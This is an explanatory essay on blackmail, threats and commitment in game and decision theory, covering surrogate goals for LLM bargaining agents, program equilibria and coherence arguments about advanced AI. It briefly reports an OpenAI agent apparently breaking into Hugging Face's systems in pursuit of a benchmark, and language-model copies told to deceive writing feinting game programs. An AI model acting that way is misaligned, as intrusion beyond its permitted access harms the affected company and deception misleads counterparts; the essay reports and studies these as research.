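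If Ann proposes 9:3 because she thinks effort should count, and Ben believes in equal shares, Ben will accept with probability just under two-thirds. If Ben proposes 6:6, Ann will accept with probability just under one-half, because she thinks he is due only three chips. Each believes that they are refusing an unfair demand and that the other is destroying chips to get more than their share. Neither needs to be lying or to want the other's loss for its own sake. A comment on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* gives a real example of this pattern: when firefighters strike, the union and the city each accuse the other of endangering the public.

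Yudkowsky's rule is meant for such disagreements, and it performs better than outright refusal. Ann and Ben still make a deal in most cases when Ann proposes and in nearly half when Ben does. The losses could be much larger outside a simple game, because people may disagree about what they are dividing as well as how to divide it.

The players could adjust their standards when others keep rejecting their offers. The children in the story learn to agree on what is fair as they play more rounds. But an agent that always adjusts will drift towards the views of whoever refuses most stubbornly, which is the exploitation the rule was meant to prevent, while one that never adjusts will keep destroying chips whenever it deals with someone who honestly disagrees.

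### Teaching language models to recognise threats

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make threats less harmful without deciding who was being fair. Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob could give his agent a *surrogate goal* of caring as much about Alice burning $100 as about the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn her money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

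For this to work, the agent must recognise the new kind of threat and respond to it exactly as it would have responded to the old kind. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory and threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn some of its own money. They tried three main methods:

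- They explained surrogate goals in a prompt and asked the model to adopt one.
- They trained GPT-3.5 further on examples of the responses they wanted.
- They divided the task into three steps with separate prompts. The model decided whether the text contained a threat to burn money, translated any such threat into the corresponding ordinary one, and then responded to the translation without seeing the original.

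Separate prompts matter because a model might give in less often if its prompt shows that the threat is only to burn money. The researchers sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in to the two kinds of threat. Further training made these rates most similar, the three-step method was almost as good, and the simple prompt was much worse. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced answers for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

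The researchers also tested whether the models would start preventing money from being burned when nobody was making a threat, for example by campaigning against an art installation that burned banknotes. In 1,216 such scenarios, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models could reason before answering and by more than 10 when they could not. Special training changed them by about 9 points. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the exact figures.

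Without extra instructions, the models handled threats poorly. In early trials, some seemed never to give in. Even strong models often gave in as readily to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that pointless threats are rare in the models' training text, where someone who makes an odd threat usually has a reason to expect it to work.

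The researchers define a threat as an announcement that one will do something harmful to the target that one would otherwise have no interest in doing, but their prompts use the term more loosely. The threats that a model should give in to include one from a competitor who will open a cheaper shop nearby unless the owner grants a 15 per cent discount, and one from an employee who will join a rival unless the employer grants a raise. Schelling would call both statements warnings rather than threats if the shop would make money and the rival pays better.

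This hardly affected the experiment, because the model only had to detect people threatening to burn their own banknotes. Hardly anyone gains from doing that, so there was no need to ask whether the speaker would do it anyway. The results therefore don't show that a model could tell the highwayman from a responder who rejects 7:5. Surrogate goals are useful partly because they make that distinction less urgent. Bob's agent can treat burnt money as it would have treated the adverts, without working out whether Alice has a fair claim to the market.

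## Does a commitment carried out automatically still have a purpose behind it?

The crime boss in the video accepted a hypnotic suggestion to blackmail the new mayor whatever the mayor does. If the mayor refuses, the boss will publish the secrets, though publishing them can no longer bring in money. If the harm has a purpose, that purpose must come from the boss's earlier decision to undergo hypnosis.

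### Five pairs of programs

One answer to the mayor question on LessWrong replaced both people with programs. The boss's program outputs 1 to blackmail and 0 to hold off, and the mayor's outputs 1 to give in and 0 to refuse. The answer went through five pairs, shown here with the payoffs from the mayor's game:

| | Boss's program | Mayor's program | Result | Mayor, boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blackmail only if the mayor would pay | Refuse a boss who runs this program | No blackmail | 0, 0 |
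| 2 | Always blackmail | Not specified | Not specified | – |
| 3 | Always blackmail | Refuse a boss who checks first, pay any other | Mayor pays | −10, 20 |
| 4 | Always blackmail | Always refuse | Boss publishes | −100, −1 |
| 5 | Run the mayor's program, and blackmail if it pays | Run the boss's program, and refuse if that makes the boss hold off | Neither program halts | – |

If a mayor's program refuses to pay only those bosses who check first, it will deter them, but it will pay a boss who always blackmails. A boss who checks therefore gains 20 by deleting the check.

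In this notation, a commitment is a program whose output doesn't depend on the other player. According to the answer, there is no paradox because each result follows from the two programs. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide which program to install.

### Getting out of the loop

In the fifth pair, the boss's program runs the mayor's, which runs the boss's, and so on forever. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, avoided such loops by having programs compare their texts instead of running each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else. Tennenholtz called such a stable pair a program equilibrium.

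This equilibrium is fragile. Two players who wrote the same rule with different spacing would defect against each other, as Caspar Oesterheld explained to Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026).

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic according to which a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself.

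Suppose the statement "both FairBots cooperate" is provable. Then each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and the statement will be true. The proof system can prove this implication from the programs' definitions, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement itself. The programs don't need to be identical or even written in the same programming language. Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that a similar result holds for programs that search for proofs with limited computing power.

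Proofs are hard to find for a program as opaque as a large neural network, so Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to simulation. His program cooperates with some small probability without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's choice. If that probability is one in ten, a chain of simulations between two such programs has ten links on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program before it copies that choice.

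In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proved that a program of this kind and a FairBot cooperate, whereas the program that looks for exact copies defects against both.

Simulation is harder with three or more players, because each program has to run several others, and each of those runs several more. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solved this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by using the same random numbers to limit the depth of every simulation.

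### What this leaves undecided about blackmail

Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its reservation value, as defined for repeated games. In the mayor's game, the boss can hold the mayor to −10 by always blackmailing, and the mayor can hold the boss to 0 by always refusing. Program equilibria can therefore produce either no blackmail, which gives both players 0, or blackmail with payment, which gives the mayor −10 and the boss 20. They can also produce an outcome in which the boss blackmails the mayor half the time and the mayor always pays, which gives the mayor −5 and the boss 10.

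Tennenholtz's programs enforce the chosen result with a minmax punishment for any player who submits a different program. The finished program contains only the punishing move, but whoever wrote it had to find the move that minimises the other player's payoff.

A new calculation for the mayor's game shows that proofs don't settle the matter either. Suppose the boss's program blackmails only if it can prove that the mayor's program pays, and the mayor's program refuses only if it can prove that the boss's program holds off. Each program would have to prove that the other's search for a proof fails. But an inconsistent system can prove anything, so proving that some statement has no proof amounts to proving that the system is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if both programs use the same axioms, both searches fail, and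 the boss holds off even though the mayor would have paid.

The outcome favours the side whose program has the stronger axioms. If the boss's program has an extra axiom, that the mayor's axioms are consistent, it can prove that the mayor's search fails, so it blackmails the mayor and gets paid. If the mayor's program has the extra axiom instead, it refuses to pay and the boss doesn't blackmail the mayor.

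With simulation, the result depends on what each program does when it stops. Suppose the programs in the fifth pair each stop with probability one in ten and then use a default. Otherwise, the boss's program blackmails if the simulated mayor pays, and the mayor's pays if the simulated boss blackmails. The payoffs below are averages:

| Boss's default | Mayor's default | Chance of blackmail | Chance mayor would pay | Mayor, boss |
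|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold off | Refuse | 0% | 0% | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Pay | 100% | 100% | −10, 20 |
| Blackmail | Refuse | 53% | 47% | −30, 4.7 |
| Hold off | Pay | 47% | 53% | −25, 4.8 |

When the boss's default is to blackmail and the mayor's is to refuse, the boss does better by using the default more often. Using it half the time raises the boss's average payoff from 4.7 to 14.7. Using it every time makes the program the fixed rule "always blackmail" and raises the payoff to 17.9. The programs now halt, but the players still have a reason to commit.

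Oesterheld told Filan that FairBot has a similar limitation. In its code, "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels. If a programmer swapped them, two copies would reliably defect, so somebody has to decide which result the programs are meant to reach.

### Boulders

If a boulder rolls towards your car, you swerve, and nobody would call this giving in to a threat. In a LessWrong debate about ignoring threats, one participant used this example to argue against treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener. But if people swerve for boulders and refuse blackmailers, blackmailers have a reason to make themselves look like boulders.

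The advice's author replied that you should swerve for a natural boulder, because swerving doesn't cause more boulders to roll your way. But you shouldn't swerve for one that somebody sent to make you swerve, or for a person who has turned into a boulder because they expected someone to give way.

Suppose a driver loses 10 units of utility by swerving and 100 by hitting a boulder. Each year *n* boulders fall naturally, and people who benefit when drivers swerve send another *k*. If the driver can't tell the two kinds apart, always swerving loses 10(*n* + *k*) a year. If the senders send no boulders at drivers who never swerve, never swerving loses 100*n*. The driver should refuse to swerve only if *k* is more than nine times *n*.

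If the senders never give up, the driver loses 100(*n* + *k*) by refusing and should always swerve. A boulder can therefore be sent with a malicious purpose and still call for the same response as a natural one. The purpose matters to the driver's policy only as evidence that refusing would reduce the number of boulders.

### Tracing the purpose back

Another participant thought that when somebody sends a rock, the relevant agent is the sender, not the rock. This suggests applying the preference-reversal test to whoever made or chose a rule. If they would have chosen a different rule if the victim's preferences were reversed, the harm has a purpose, even if the rule itself doesn't respond to anything. The soldier's land mine and the boss's two-row script both fit this proposal.

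Sometimes a program contains traces of its author's aims, though a script with two rows has little room for them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had the language model Kimi K2 write Python programs that played repeated games and could read their opponents' code. They told some copies of the model to maximise their payoffs, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. Only the copies told to deceive wrote programs with feints, although they did not do much better than their opponents.

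A company employs a clerk to answer complaints but doesn't allow the clerk to grant refunds. The clerk refuses every customer because that is the job. Applying the test means asking why the company withheld the authority. If it wanted to prevent clerks from stealing, the customers' frustration is a side effect. If it wanted to make complaining so unpleasant that customers would give up, their frustration is a means, even if the clerk is sorry for them. One participant in the boulder debate suggested that real companies use staff this way.

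A delegate may also have aims that the sender lacks. If the clerk enjoys upsetting people and invents extra forms for them to fill in, that purpose didn't come from the company. Anyone tracing a rule back to its maker should therefore also examine the agent that carries it out.

The hypnotised boss both made the commitment and carries it out. Before the hypnosis, the boss wanted the mayor to believe that refusal would bring ruin, and used the hypnotic suggestion to achieve this. If the mayor had wanted the secrets published, the boss would have had no use for the suggestion. The later harm therefore comes from the boss's earlier purpose, even if the boss no longer remembers it.

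Suppose instead that the boss went to a hypnotist to give up smoking and received the suggestion "always finish what you start", which also makes the boss carry out a threat that had been a bluff. The boss made the threat on purpose, but carrying it out is an accidental result of the treatment, which was not meant to frighten anyone.

A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, but stings protect the colony's honey because animals dislike them. If bears had always enjoyed being stung, natural selection would probably have produced some other defence. The reversal test therefore gives a positive result for the process that produced the sting. Millikan would say that the sting has a function, but nobody made it, so that function isn't anyone's purpose. A positive result is therefore evidence of purpose only if the process included someone who could act for reasons.

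A hiker cannot deter bees by refusing to be frightened of them, because one person's policy has no noticeable effect on how bees evolve. The hiker should treat the swarm as a natural hazard, like a boulder. Much the same may be true of a person with an inherited tendency to take revenge, though such a person can also have purposes of their own.

### Intending to do what you have no reason to do

The philosopher Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle* separates the reasons for making a plan from the reasons for carrying it out. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. It would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You get the money before the afternoon and don't have to drink the toxin to keep it.

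Once the money is yours, you have no reason to drink. If you can foresee this at midnight, it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to drink. Kavka assumed a perfect detector of intentions. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, modelled an imperfect one and put the accuracy of existing lie detectors at 70 to 80 per cent. At 75 per cent, forming the intention would still be very valuable, since it would raise your chance of winning from 25 to 75 per cent, but you cannot form an intention just because it would win you a prize.

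The nuclear case in Kavka's paper on deterrence has the same structure, with much more at stake. A nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate, and its rival would detect a bluff. Retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody. Kavka drew three paradoxical conclusions:

- It can be right to form the intention to do something that it would be wrong to do.
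- A rational and morally good agent cannot form that intention, because the agent recognises conclusive reasons against the act.
- It can be right for such an agent to try to become less good, in order to be able to form it.

Kavka thought a defender would rarely need a real intention to retaliate, because it can usually bluff. He also pointed out that a nation's reason for wanting such an intention is separate from any wish to carry it out. The nation wants to prevent an attack, and if the intention works, the retaliation never happens. If deterrence fails, launching the missiles carries out a plan that had a purpose, but the launch no longer serves that purpose.

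According to *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991), David Gauthier argued that if forming an intention is the best thing for an agent to do, then it is rational both to form it and to act on it. By this reasoning, the nation should retaliate and the winner of the million should drink the toxin. But the benefit came from having the intention, and the agent already has that benefit when the time comes to act.

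According to MacIntosh, Gauthier's 1984 theory covered both threats and assurances, such as a promise to cooperate, while his 1994 theory covered only assurances. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier asked whether carrying out a plan leaves the agent better off than never having adopted it. Someone who drinks the toxin after winning a million dollars is better off. A boss who publishes after a refusal is worse off, getting −1 instead of the 0 they would have had without the plan.

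The mayor's commitment to refuse also fails this standard. A mayor who carries it out gets −100, whereas one who had never made it would have paid and got −10. On Gauthier's later view, therefore, neither the boss nor the mayor has a reason to follow through once deterrence has failed, and each would need something like hypnosis to do so.

### Does a bound agent decide anything?

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque one contains a million dollars or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, agrees that if you could bind yourself beforehand to take only the opaque box, you should. But he argues that when the time came, you would be an automaton executing an earlier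 plan, not someone deciding to take one box.

If Schwarz is right, the hypnotised boss doesn't decide on the night of publication to ruin the mayor, but the ruin may still have a purpose. Someone who decides in the evening to catch an early train may walk to the station half asleep, without reconsidering, and still go there on purpose. In this respect the boss is more like a timer, because a bound agent can't reconsider, whereas the walker could turn back on learning that the train wasn't running.

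But the hypnotist's suggestion leaves the boss to work out how to ruin the mayor. If the Gazette has closed, the boss must find another outlet, compare audiences and perhaps persuade an editor. The boss makes all these decisions in order to ruin the mayor, without ever deciding whether to do so. By Bratman's standard, the hypnotised boss still has an intention, because it guides the search for means, while a midnight script makes no such decisions and only carries out somebody else's intention.

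Schwarz also doubts that it is generally wise to bind oneself. In a variation he calls *Newcomb's Revenge*, the predictor puts the million in the opaque box only if you are the sort of person who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new game, but people disposed to take one in the original get $1,000, while the others get $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks both games reward a disposition in the same way, though supporters of logical decision theory may call the new one unfair. A commenter replied that people often reward trustworthiness, while predictors who punish it are rare. Whether a policy of refusal is beneficial likewise depends on how many blackmailers will punish refusers even at a loss to themselves.

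### Four probabilities

Even a very small rule can extort. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player defects against a cooperator. They found rules that remember only the last round and force an opponent to accept an unequal share. One of them consists of four probabilities:

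| Last round | Chance that the rule cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the rule cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

In the long run, whatever the opponent does, the rule's average gain over mutual defection is three times the opponent's. Against someone who always cooperates, the rule cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. It averages about 3.73 per round and the opponent about 1.91, which are gains of 2.73 and 0.91 over the 1 each would get if both defected.

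An opponent that adjusts its play to its own payoffs will learn to cooperate fully, since that is its best reply. An opponent that understands the extorter's rule can treat the game as an ultimatum and defect until the extorter changes the rule. During the defection, both get 1, and the extorter loses three times as much as the refuser.

The rule contains no payoffs and no model of the opponent, and it stays the same if we reverse the opponent's preferences. Any purpose behind the extortion must belong to whoever chose the rule's numbers. Press and Dyson's method calculates those numbers from both players' payoffs, so someone who uses it to get three times the opponent's gain intends the unequal division, while someone who typed the same fractions at random does not.

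Even a deliberate user of the rule isn't trying to minimise the opponent's utility. The rule's gain rises with the opponent's, so the user wants the opponent to do fairly well. The opponent's losses after defecting are only a means of encouraging it to cooperate.

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, give an algorithm that contains an explicit minimising step. It finds the best commitment for a player who can make its own act depend on the other player's:

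1. Find the outcome that the committing player likes best, and promise to do its part in it.
2. For every other act the opponent might choose, threaten the reply that minimises the opponent's payoff.
3. If the opponent can do no better than comply, adopt this plan. Otherwise, try the next-best outcome.

This program contains an instruction to minimise another agent's utility. Its output is a table of replies, which a simpler program could use without containing that instruction. Someone who saw only the table would have to ask how it was made to learn whether it was meant to minimise the other agent's utility.

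### Why should the target's commitment win?

In the mayor's game, this algorithm produces both the extortion and the defence against it, depending on which side runs it and commits first. If the boss commits first, the boss's best outcome is blackmail followed by payment, and the reply that hurts a refusing mayor most is publication. The boss therefore always blackmails, and the mayor gets −10 while the boss gets 20. If the mayor commits first, the mayor's best outcome is no blackmail, and the reply that hurts a blackmailer most is refusal, so both get 0.

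Harrenstein and colleagues prove that committing first never hurts in a two-player game of this kind, so both players want to be first. The symmetry objection to ignoring threats is that both sides have a reason to adopt a policy that doesn't depend on the other's, the target so that threateners will give up and the threatener so that targets will give in.

The person who wrote the five program pairs went further and argued that any abstract solution must treat the two sides alike, because the meaning of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. But the payoffs are not arbitrary. If both sides commit, the mayor loses 100 and the boss loses 1, which favours the boss.

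Yudkowsky's reply, that the side which does nothing has the advantage, depends on threateners having no reason to act unless they expect payment. Other participants on the forum have suggested that targets could cooperate. A government that publicly refuses to negotiate with terrorists protects other governments as well as itself, and Oesterheld compared such a rule to part of a country's source code. But threateners can cooperate too, and in the mayor's game a boss who always blackmails still makes a profit unless more than 95 per cent of mayors refuse.

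Cooperation among targets would not deter Nesov's "stupid" blackmailers either, since they never respond to refusal. A later forum answer described the two policies as rival factions, with the result depending on which has more power. That prediction may be realistic, but it gives a weak target no reason to expect refusal to work.

Another proposal would reduce the damage from threats without necessarily preventing them. Players who can read each other's programs might agree on a way to avoid most of the harm when a threat fails, much as surrogate goals do. The boss would still have committed in order to exploit the mayor's fear, and the mayor might still lose something, but neither would have to carry out a plan that leaves both worse off.

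## What do "sufficiently intelligent" and "coherent" mean here?

The person who asked about the mayor and the crime boss supposed that "sufficiently intelligent / coherent" actors could deter blackmail without a hypnotist. The phrase could mean at least five things, but the claim depends on only two.

| Possible meaning | Role in the claim |
|---|---|
| Nobody can exploit the agent's preferences | Not enough, because such an agent may still pay |
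| The agent does well in many different environments | Not enough, because it may have learned to pay |
| The agent predicts the other side's program accurately | The boss must do this, or the mayor's policy will not deter the boss |
| The agent can reason without limit | Not needed, and no help to two programs that simulate each other forever |
| The agent accepts a decision theory that tells it to carry out the best policy | The mayor must do this, or the mayor will pay when the blackmail arrives |

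"Coherent" normally refers to the first meaning in the table, which is why it is surprising that the claim does not depend on it.

### Going in circles

An agent is coherent if its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The usual argument for being coherent is that other agents can take money from one that isn't. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives an example of what philosophers call a money pump, based on one by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A traveller would rather be in San Francisco than Berkeley, in San Jose than San Francisco, and in Berkeley than San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, the traveller pays $50 for a taxi on each leg, arrives back in Berkeley with $150 less, and may be ready to set off again.

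Preferences about chances can also lead to a loss. Many people would choose a certain $1 million over a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but would choose a 9 per cent chance of $5 million over a 10 per cent chance of $1 million. Suppose winning nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility *v*. The first choice requires 1 to be greater than 0.9*v*, so *v* must be below 10/9. The second requires 0.09*v* to be greater than 0.1, so *v* must be above 10/9, and therefore no utility function fits both choices.

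Someone with these preferences will pay a cent to swap a 10 per cent chance of $1 million for a 9 per cent chance of $5 million. Suppose two ten-sided dice then decide the result, and either gamble can win only if the first die shows a nine. If it does, the choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, so the person pays another cent to swap back to the $1 million.

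John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between lotteries fit some utility function, in the sense that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
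- **Independence:** an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, if it gets the same thing otherwise.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The taxi passenger violates transitivity, and the gambler violates independence.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem only provides a mathematical representation of coherent choices, and does not deal with losing money. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* distinguishes results of this kind from those that attach a penalty to incoherence.

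A mayor who pays can be coherent. The mayor prefers 0 to −10 and −10 to −100, and picks the best outcome still available when the boss calls. Even if the boss calls every week, the mayor isn't being money-pumped in the way the taxi passenger is. The passenger could have kept the $150 by staying in Berkeley, whereas a mayor who refuses gets −100. Comparing whole policies doesn't show that the mayor is incoherent either, since neither paying nor refusing is better against every kind of boss.

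### Why capable agents should look coherent

Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful AI systems will appear coherent to people. His *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. The administrator can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he buys the transplant instead of the machine, he saves two fewer people and has $900,000 less to spend on others. Once he can no longer save more lives by reallocating money in this way, his choices will look as if he puts a roughly consistent price on a life, even if he has never thought of one and would be horrified by the idea.

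According to the argument about AI, such mistakes get removed because programmers don't want a system that wastes money on taxis, training rewards systems that avoid waste, and a capable system may notice the waste and correct it. If a mistake is simple enough for people to predict, the system can presumably find it too. Arbital concludes that people will not be able to predict any large violation of coherence.

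This is weaker than saying that the system will be coherent. Perfect coherence takes too much computation. For example, an agent may give a mathematical statement a low probability, then give a higher probability to the claim that both the statement and an intermediate result are true, because the intermediate result suggests a proof. Some inconsistencies may also be too harmless to be worth fixing. And someone might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computers while preventing it from improving itself, so its mistakes might remain.

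### The robot that twitches

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah accepted that powerful agents should look coherent to us, but denied that this tells us anything about their goals. For any agent, we can write a utility function that gives 1 to the action its policy prescribes after each possible history and 0 to any other action. The agent maximises this function perfectly. McGregor and colleagues used a similar construction to find a goal for every deterministic policy.

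In the discussion that followed, the standard example was a robot that twitches because its motors are connected to a random number generator. If it breaks down and stops twitching, we can say it assigned utility 1 to breaking down at that moment. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might guard its power supply and stockpile spare parts, but this one does neither.

The same freedom can make the taxi passenger count as coherent. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* compares such cases to an airline boasting that it money-pumped a customer who flew away and came home again. The customer doesn't mind, because they wanted the trip. Showing that a traveller is wasting money requires assuming that they care about where they end up and not about the journey.

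*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but replies that it misses a connection. If treating a system as a maximiser is a *useful* way to predict it, the system will seem goal-directed. Shah's utility function is useless for prediction because one must already know what the robot will do to write the function down. This reply works for the same reason as Dennett's answer about the lectern, which also appeals to predictive usefulness. But the reply relies on an additional fact about the system, and Shah claimed only that some such fact was necessary.

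Yudkowsky later replied instead that developers train AI systems by grading final outcomes. He argued that a system that goes in circles will get poor grades, so training will not leave it with a strange preference for circular journeys. He mentioned Hugging Face as a practical example, apparently meaning the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into that company's systems in pursuit of a benchmark (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*).

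Another participant thought this reply contained two arguments: that training makes a system care about outcomes, and that a capable system that cares about outcomes will pursue them consistently. Shah had objected only to leaving out the first. The participant imagined a pretend stock market in a classroom where the teenagers leave easy profits everywhere, because they don't care about their fake money and only want prices to hit numbers they find funny. Someone answered that these teenagers would soon run out of fake money, leaving the market to those who wanted it. That is a good reason to expect coherent traders to dominate markets, but it relies on traders dropping out when they run out of money, not on a theorem about coherence.

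### The egg and the wedding album

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT) disputed an earlier step. Thornley denied that any theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility must sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by their own standards. Such an agent might have *incomplete* preferences and still never choose a strategy like that.

Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have what EJT calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

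A gap seems to allow a money pump, but it doesn't force anyone into one. The person could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, since they don't prefer either, and then swap the album for the egg alone, again without acting against any preference. They would have lost a dollar. To avoid this, EJT suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Under this policy, a person who has given up the egg and the dollar will not accept the egg alone. EJT argues that if the agent knows which trades are coming, can plan ahead and has transitive strict preferences, the policy protects it from every money pump for completeness without ever making it act against a preference.

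Critics answered in several ways:

- Some thought EJT had simply chosen too narrow a definition of "coherence theorem", since nobody doubts that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved something. EJT replied that the narrow claim is the one the argument about AI needs.
- Others said that an agent following the policy will look as if it has complete preferences once it has made enough choices. EJT replied that what the agent does still depends on what it has already turned down. Another reader added that it might take a very long time to face enough choices, or never do so.
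- One critic asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent with gaps. EJT described its preferences but not what it would do in the world.
- Someone pointed out that the policy gives bad advice after an unlucky gamble. An agent that turned down X for a gamble and lost should be willing to accept something slightly worse than X. EJT agreed, and limited the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since turning down X.

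EJT also conceded in this discussion that an AI system might not know which trades it will be offered, in which case some money pumps for transitivity might work. The argument therefore shows that an agent can have gaps without being exploitable, but not that training would leave gaps in a powerful AI.

Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who defends the axioms with money pumps, assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. An agent following EJT's policy breaks this rule, because it cares about what it turned down earlier. A mayor who refuses after the boss has called breaks it too, because the reason for refusing was to prevent a call that has already happened. So anyone who uses Gustafsson's argument to show that intelligent agents have complete preferences can't also say that such agents refuse blackmail without a hypnotist. The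 mayor's case is also harder than the one EJT considered, because refusing the boss gives the mayor −100 instead of −10, while turning down the egg leaves EJT's agent no worse off by its own standards.

### Measuring intelligence

"Intelligent" has a well-known mathematical definition as well. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its performance across all computable environments, with simple environments counting more:

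intelligence of π = sum over environments μ of 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description (its Kolmogorov complexity), so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. This length depends on the *reference machine*, which is in effect the programming language the descriptions are written in.

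Two environments, each lasting many weeks, show the effect of this choice. In one, blackmailers give up on anyone who has refused a few times, and in the other they never give up. To fit the scale, −100 counts as 0, −10 as 0.9, and 0 as 1. In the long run, a mayor who always refuses gets close to 1 where blackmailers give up and 0 where they don't. A mayor who always pays gets 0.9 in both.

| Bits needed if blackmailers give up | Bits needed if they never do | Refuser's score | Payer's score |
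|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.008 | 0.120 |

The refuser is slightly more intelligent on one machine, and the payer is far more intelligent on the other. The real sum covers infinitely many environments, and nobody can calculate it exactly. The lengths on two machines differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but there is no limit on how long that program can be. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that any computable policy, however foolish, gets almost the highest possible score on some reference machine. People could agree to use an ordinary programming language as the reference machine, but the score would still depend partly on that choice.

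The definition also leaves out the situation in the mayor's story, in which a boss predicts the mayor's refusal from source code before the mayor has done anything. The environments it sums over react to what an agent does but cannot read the agent's program. Even a very high score on this measure would therefore not imply that the mayor refuses such a boss.

### Confused enemies and consistent ones

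An incoherent agent can harm someone on purpose. According to *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, neither humans nor any other animals are strongly coherent, yet people do things on purpose. Suppose the boss prefers the Gazette to the Herald, the Herald to the Post and the Post to the Gazette, but would rather use any of them than leave the mayor alone. The boss may waste a lot of money switching newspapers, but the mayor's ruin is still the purpose if the boss would drop the plan on learning that the mayor was going to be ruined anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition doesn't apply directly, because it requires expected utilities, but the behavioural version of Ward and colleagues requires only the boss's choices.

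The twitching robot, by contrast, is coherent, because Shah's utility function fits it, but that gives us no reason to say it has purposes. The function assigns value only to the robot's acts, not to their effects, so the robot would have the same reason to twitch even if any of those effects were certain to happen anyway.

One could, however, write the same kind of function for the boss, so that the mayor's ruin seems no part of the boss's aim. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour does not single out one reward function. An observer who applies the fixed-outcome test therefore needs a utility function that the program actually uses or that predicts it well, not just any function that fits. Otherwise, the observer has to watch how the program behaves when an outcome is guaranteed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the related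 point that coherence arguments apply only to creatures whose own choices might frustrate their preferences.

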